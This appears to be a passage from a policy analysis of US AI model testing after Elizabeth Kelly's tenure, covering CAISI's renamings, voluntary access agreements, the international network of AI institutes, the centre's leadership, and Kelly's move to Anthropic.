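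Kelly was right that the first two agreements were just the start of wider access, but publication became more restricted. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements later in May, without explanation. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) that CAISI had become a trusted resource for American developers and that publishing its findings helped other researchers. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

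President Trump had signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This is a step forward, since the 2024 announcement gave no period, but 30 days is a maximum and an earlier draft reportedly had 90. Developers still take part voluntarily. The order covers models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which ones do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because the same official helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA director also decides when to share results with developers, whereas in 2024 the companies routinely received the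 findings before release.

That same month, the government restricted models by other means. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which Anthropic then took offline, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before it went offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Business leaders and senior officials mattered more. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The missing power to delay a release was therefore only part of the problem, because the government paid little attention to its own testers even when it did restrict models.

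Britain's experience suggests that voluntary access can achieve more than this. UK AISI has no regulatory power either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In their published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that remain secret, but this is still the best evidence that a tester that depends on companies' permission can improve their products, if it has enough staff and the companies want to listen.

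### Access in late 2026

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed the framework on 3 August 2026 but did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. The framework was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed again, to CAISSI, has a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot judge how large. Some public work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre.

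At the end of September, the heads of the largest AI companies also signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House to work with outside auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings, and that there is no stated penalty for breaking the promise.

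In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could in principle learn more than Kelly's institute did in 2024, because they may see how the companies train and monitor their models, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before launch.

How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators are free to publish, which matters even more now that the government's own testers have gone quiet. The evaluators probably also lack the NSA's classified knowledge of cyberattacks, and access to such knowledge was Kelly's best argument for having the government do the testing. Working inside a company also doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

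## The international network, Kelly's departure and what followed

Part of Kelly's work involved other governments, which put it outside any new president's control. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United States announced a network of national AI safety institutes. Kelly told TIME that she wanted its members to learn from one another without duplicating work, and to move towards similar tests.

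### A network of testers

Kelly told CSIS that July that the network was to be "decentralized" and "nimble". Allen asked whether she had a precedent in mind and mentioned the international bodies for atomic energy and civil aviation, but she chose neither. She wanted researchers to meet and compare methods, and she left the big promises to the summits of leaders and ministers. She said the world spent far less on AI safety than on AI development, so it made no sense for Canada, Singapore and the United States each to do the same research.

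Allen argued that countries needed comparable tests even if their standards differed. Europe might require a safety score of ten and America only a five, but both had to agree on what a ten was, or every company would need separate technical staff for each market. Kelly agreed that a common scale was one of the results she hoped for. Members with very different laws could share this goal, since the European Union's AI Office enforces binding rules and Kelly's institute could not.

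The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which took the chair. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million, mainly for research on synthetic content. That total counts only one year of South Korea's four-year pledge. The largest first-year contribution, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and also covered other AI work in poorer countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, which put the American share at risk.

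Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model that should work only from a given text adds things the text does not contain. The most useful lesson was that small differences in how the testers worked could change the results. Kelly's institute ran into this problem within a month, when its second report gave an Anthropic model different scores from the first.

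Its joint statement on risk was less substantial. Members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments seem unlikely to object to any of these principles, and the statement did not specify how to put them into practice.

At the Reuters NEXT conference in December, Kelly described the meeting as "getting the nerds in the room", Dastin and colleagues reported.

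### The network without "safety"

The network outlasted the administration that started it. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. Britain became the coordinator, but the UK government still listed all ten original members, including the United States. The government's announcement repeated much of Kelly's earlier argument about trust and innovation.

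In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds most notably on a NIST document, so American work still shapes the network even though Britain coordinates it. The Canadian institute also published an argument that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can and withhold only details such as weapons-related test data and new jailbreaks.

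The network's first guidance took more than a year and a half, but it is close to what Kelly wanted and should make test results easier to compare. It does not require members to run tests or share their findings with each other, and by mid-2026 the American government had told its own testers to stop publishing their model reviews.

### "A fundamentally bipartisan issue"

In September 2024 TIME asked Kelly how a Trump presidency would affect her institute. She called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue", and said Americans were united in wanting to prevent malicious use of AI that could harm national security. In December, after Trump's election win, she gave the same answer at the Reuters conference. She could hardly have said otherwise if she wanted the institute to survive, but she also had some evidence, since senators from both parties were backing a bill to authorise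 it.

Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, and Kelly left on 5 February 2025, almost exactly a year after her appointment. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". Dastin reported for Reuters that the Trump administration's plans for the institute were unclear. He gave no reason for her departure, and the timing alone can't show whether the administration pushed her out or she chose to go.

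Kelly had hoped that the network's technical work would feed into the next AI summit, in Paris, which had a track on safety. She had left the institute by the time the summit opened on 10 February. Vice President J.D. Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain did not sign either, but it kept its institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute that month.

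Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. Part of his department's explanation would have fitted Kelly's approach. As quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the department wanted to "evaluate and understand the capabilities of these rapidly developing systems" and find weaknesses in American and foreign systems. But Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

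Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. Americans for Responsible Innovation emphasized continuity, saying the survival of the institute's core mission reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public".

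### What the centre is for now

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the centre still tests ordinary commercial models. The duties on its website closely follow those that SSTI, a nonprofit that covers innovation policy, reported in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

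The table compares Kelly's 2024 descriptions of her institute with the centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | Kelly's institute, 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety, privacy, synthetic content and discrimination | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
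| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Work abroad | Similar tests and standards among allies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards |

The shorter list of risks probably changed the testing less than it seems to. The institute's published tests of Claude and o1 were already mostly about hacking, biology and software, and its misuse guidance left out discrimination. Cooperation with the security agencies also continued. In November 2024 Kelly's institute took charge of TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI has a similar duty to develop tests with other agencies.

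The centre also has to study rival countries' models, including by looking for hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence. Kelly did not mention such work when she described her plans to CSIS, though her concern with national security could easily have led her to it.

The bigger change is in the purpose of this work. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was to support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and the second was to shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Kelly also wanted adoption, but she argued that it would come from safety and trust. A centre with adoption as a direct goal has more reason to withhold bad test results, because they discourage customers.

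### Who runs it

The centre has struggled to keep a director. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026, but then chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

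In November, ABC News reported that the post was still vacant. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been filling in since July while running the rest of the agency. He was an engineering dean at Purdue University, and according to ANSI (2026), his research has focused on microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. Kelly had no technical training in AI either, but leading the institute was her only job.

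It is also unclear how much Raman decides. According to the report by The Information that Reuters relayed, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be brought closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

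Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, the same amount senators requested for Kelly's institute in January 2024. ABC News put the British institute's budget at about eight times that, while other estimates put the difference at roughly sixfold.

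Support in Congress has held up better. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026). The White House has also shifted. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) described the June order on early access to models as an attempt to balance fears of catastrophic cyberattacks with a policy that favours innovation.

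Kelly was right that politicians from both parties would want the government to test AI for threats to national security. She was too optimistic if she thought their agreement would protect the institution itself. Because no law established it, the administration could rename it twice, change its goals and restrict what it published without asking Congress. Obernolte's bill could make the centre harder to abolish, but the centre's independence would depend on whether the law also protected its leadership and its right to publish.

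### Kelly at Anthropic

By December 2025, Kelly was Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic. She described her work there in a Fortune commentary that month, *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025). She wrote that AI would transform the world only if its benefits reached beyond the richest and most technically skilled organisations, and that this belief had drawn her to the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

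The article does not give her start date. Concordia's biography lists the same job title but no date, so neither source confirms that she still held the post in late 2026.

Her team works on global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education, according to Anthropic. The company says it chose fields where AI could do the most humanitarian good in the near term. Its stated goals include detecting and treating rare diseases better and enabling every child to read, write and reason.

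Kelly's article is mainly about nonprofits. She wrote that Anthropic had worked with almost 100 of them ("over 100" in the headline) over the past year to build a programme for the sector. The programme included a free AI course, with 15-minute lessons for busy staff, and three new connections between Claude and software that nonprofits use. The International Rescue Committee was using Claude to communicate with local partners in emergencies, and Robin Hood, a charity that fights poverty in New York, was using it for coding and administration.

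Kelly wrote that the Epilepsy Foundation was providing round-the-clock support through Claude to 3.4 million Americans with epilepsy. That is roughly everyone in the country who has the condition, so it is almost certainly the number of people who could use the service rather than the number who do. She also suggested, without citing a study, that AI could cut 100 hours of work on grant proposals and similar documents to 20. Her examples show that organisations use Claude for useful things, but not how much those organisations or the people they serve benefit.

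The work also has a commercial side. Anthropic advertised for a *Solutions Marketing Lead, Beneficial Deployments* to position Claude as "the trusted AI partner" for nonprofits, universities and health organisations. Marketing can help a charity find a tool it needs, and Kelly was open about the wider benefit to Anthropic, writing that lessons about privacy and trust from this work informed how the company deployed AI everywhere. She has carried her argument about trust and adoption over from government quite easily, though her employer now makes the product.

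### When a tester joins a company it tested

Kelly led the institute when it signed its agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 and when it tested Claude that autumn. Moves like hers raise the question of whether officials will go easy on companies they might want to work for. An official could also bring the new employer confidential knowledge, in this case about its competitor OpenAI and about how the government tests models.

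The institute already depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and the hope of a well-paid job would give officials a personal reason to keep that goodwill. Its influence also depended largely on outsiders believing that it reported its findings honestly.

The published record of Kelly's year shows little sign of favouritism towards Anthropic, her future employer. The institute's most embarrassing published finding was about Anthropic's safeguards, and Kelly had no power to approve a model or award the company a licence. This doesn't rule out favours that outsiders could not see, such as a gentler private conversation.

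Federal law covers part of the problem. Officials who are negotiating a job must stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer's finances. After leaving, they may never represent that employer to the government on a contract or other specific matter between the government and particular parties if they took a substantial personal part in it. They may still advise colleagues in private. Kelly's published work at Anthropic concerns charities, health and education, which are not closely related to negotiating model tests, but her knowledge of the institute would be useful anywhere in the company.

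There is a good case for allowing such moves. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, and a government that refused to hire them would have weaker testers. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he designed Kelly's tests, and the Commerce Department chose Burns, at least briefly, after he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Many such experts would not take a government salary for a year or two if they could not return to industry afterwards. Former officials can also bring companies a better understanding of public risks.

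A waiting period before an official joins a company that the institute has tested would reduce the risk of favouritism, though a long one would put off recruits. Publishing test results has fewer drawbacks and lets outsiders look for favouritism. They could check the institute's reports on Claude and o1, but they cannot check results that its successor keeps secret.
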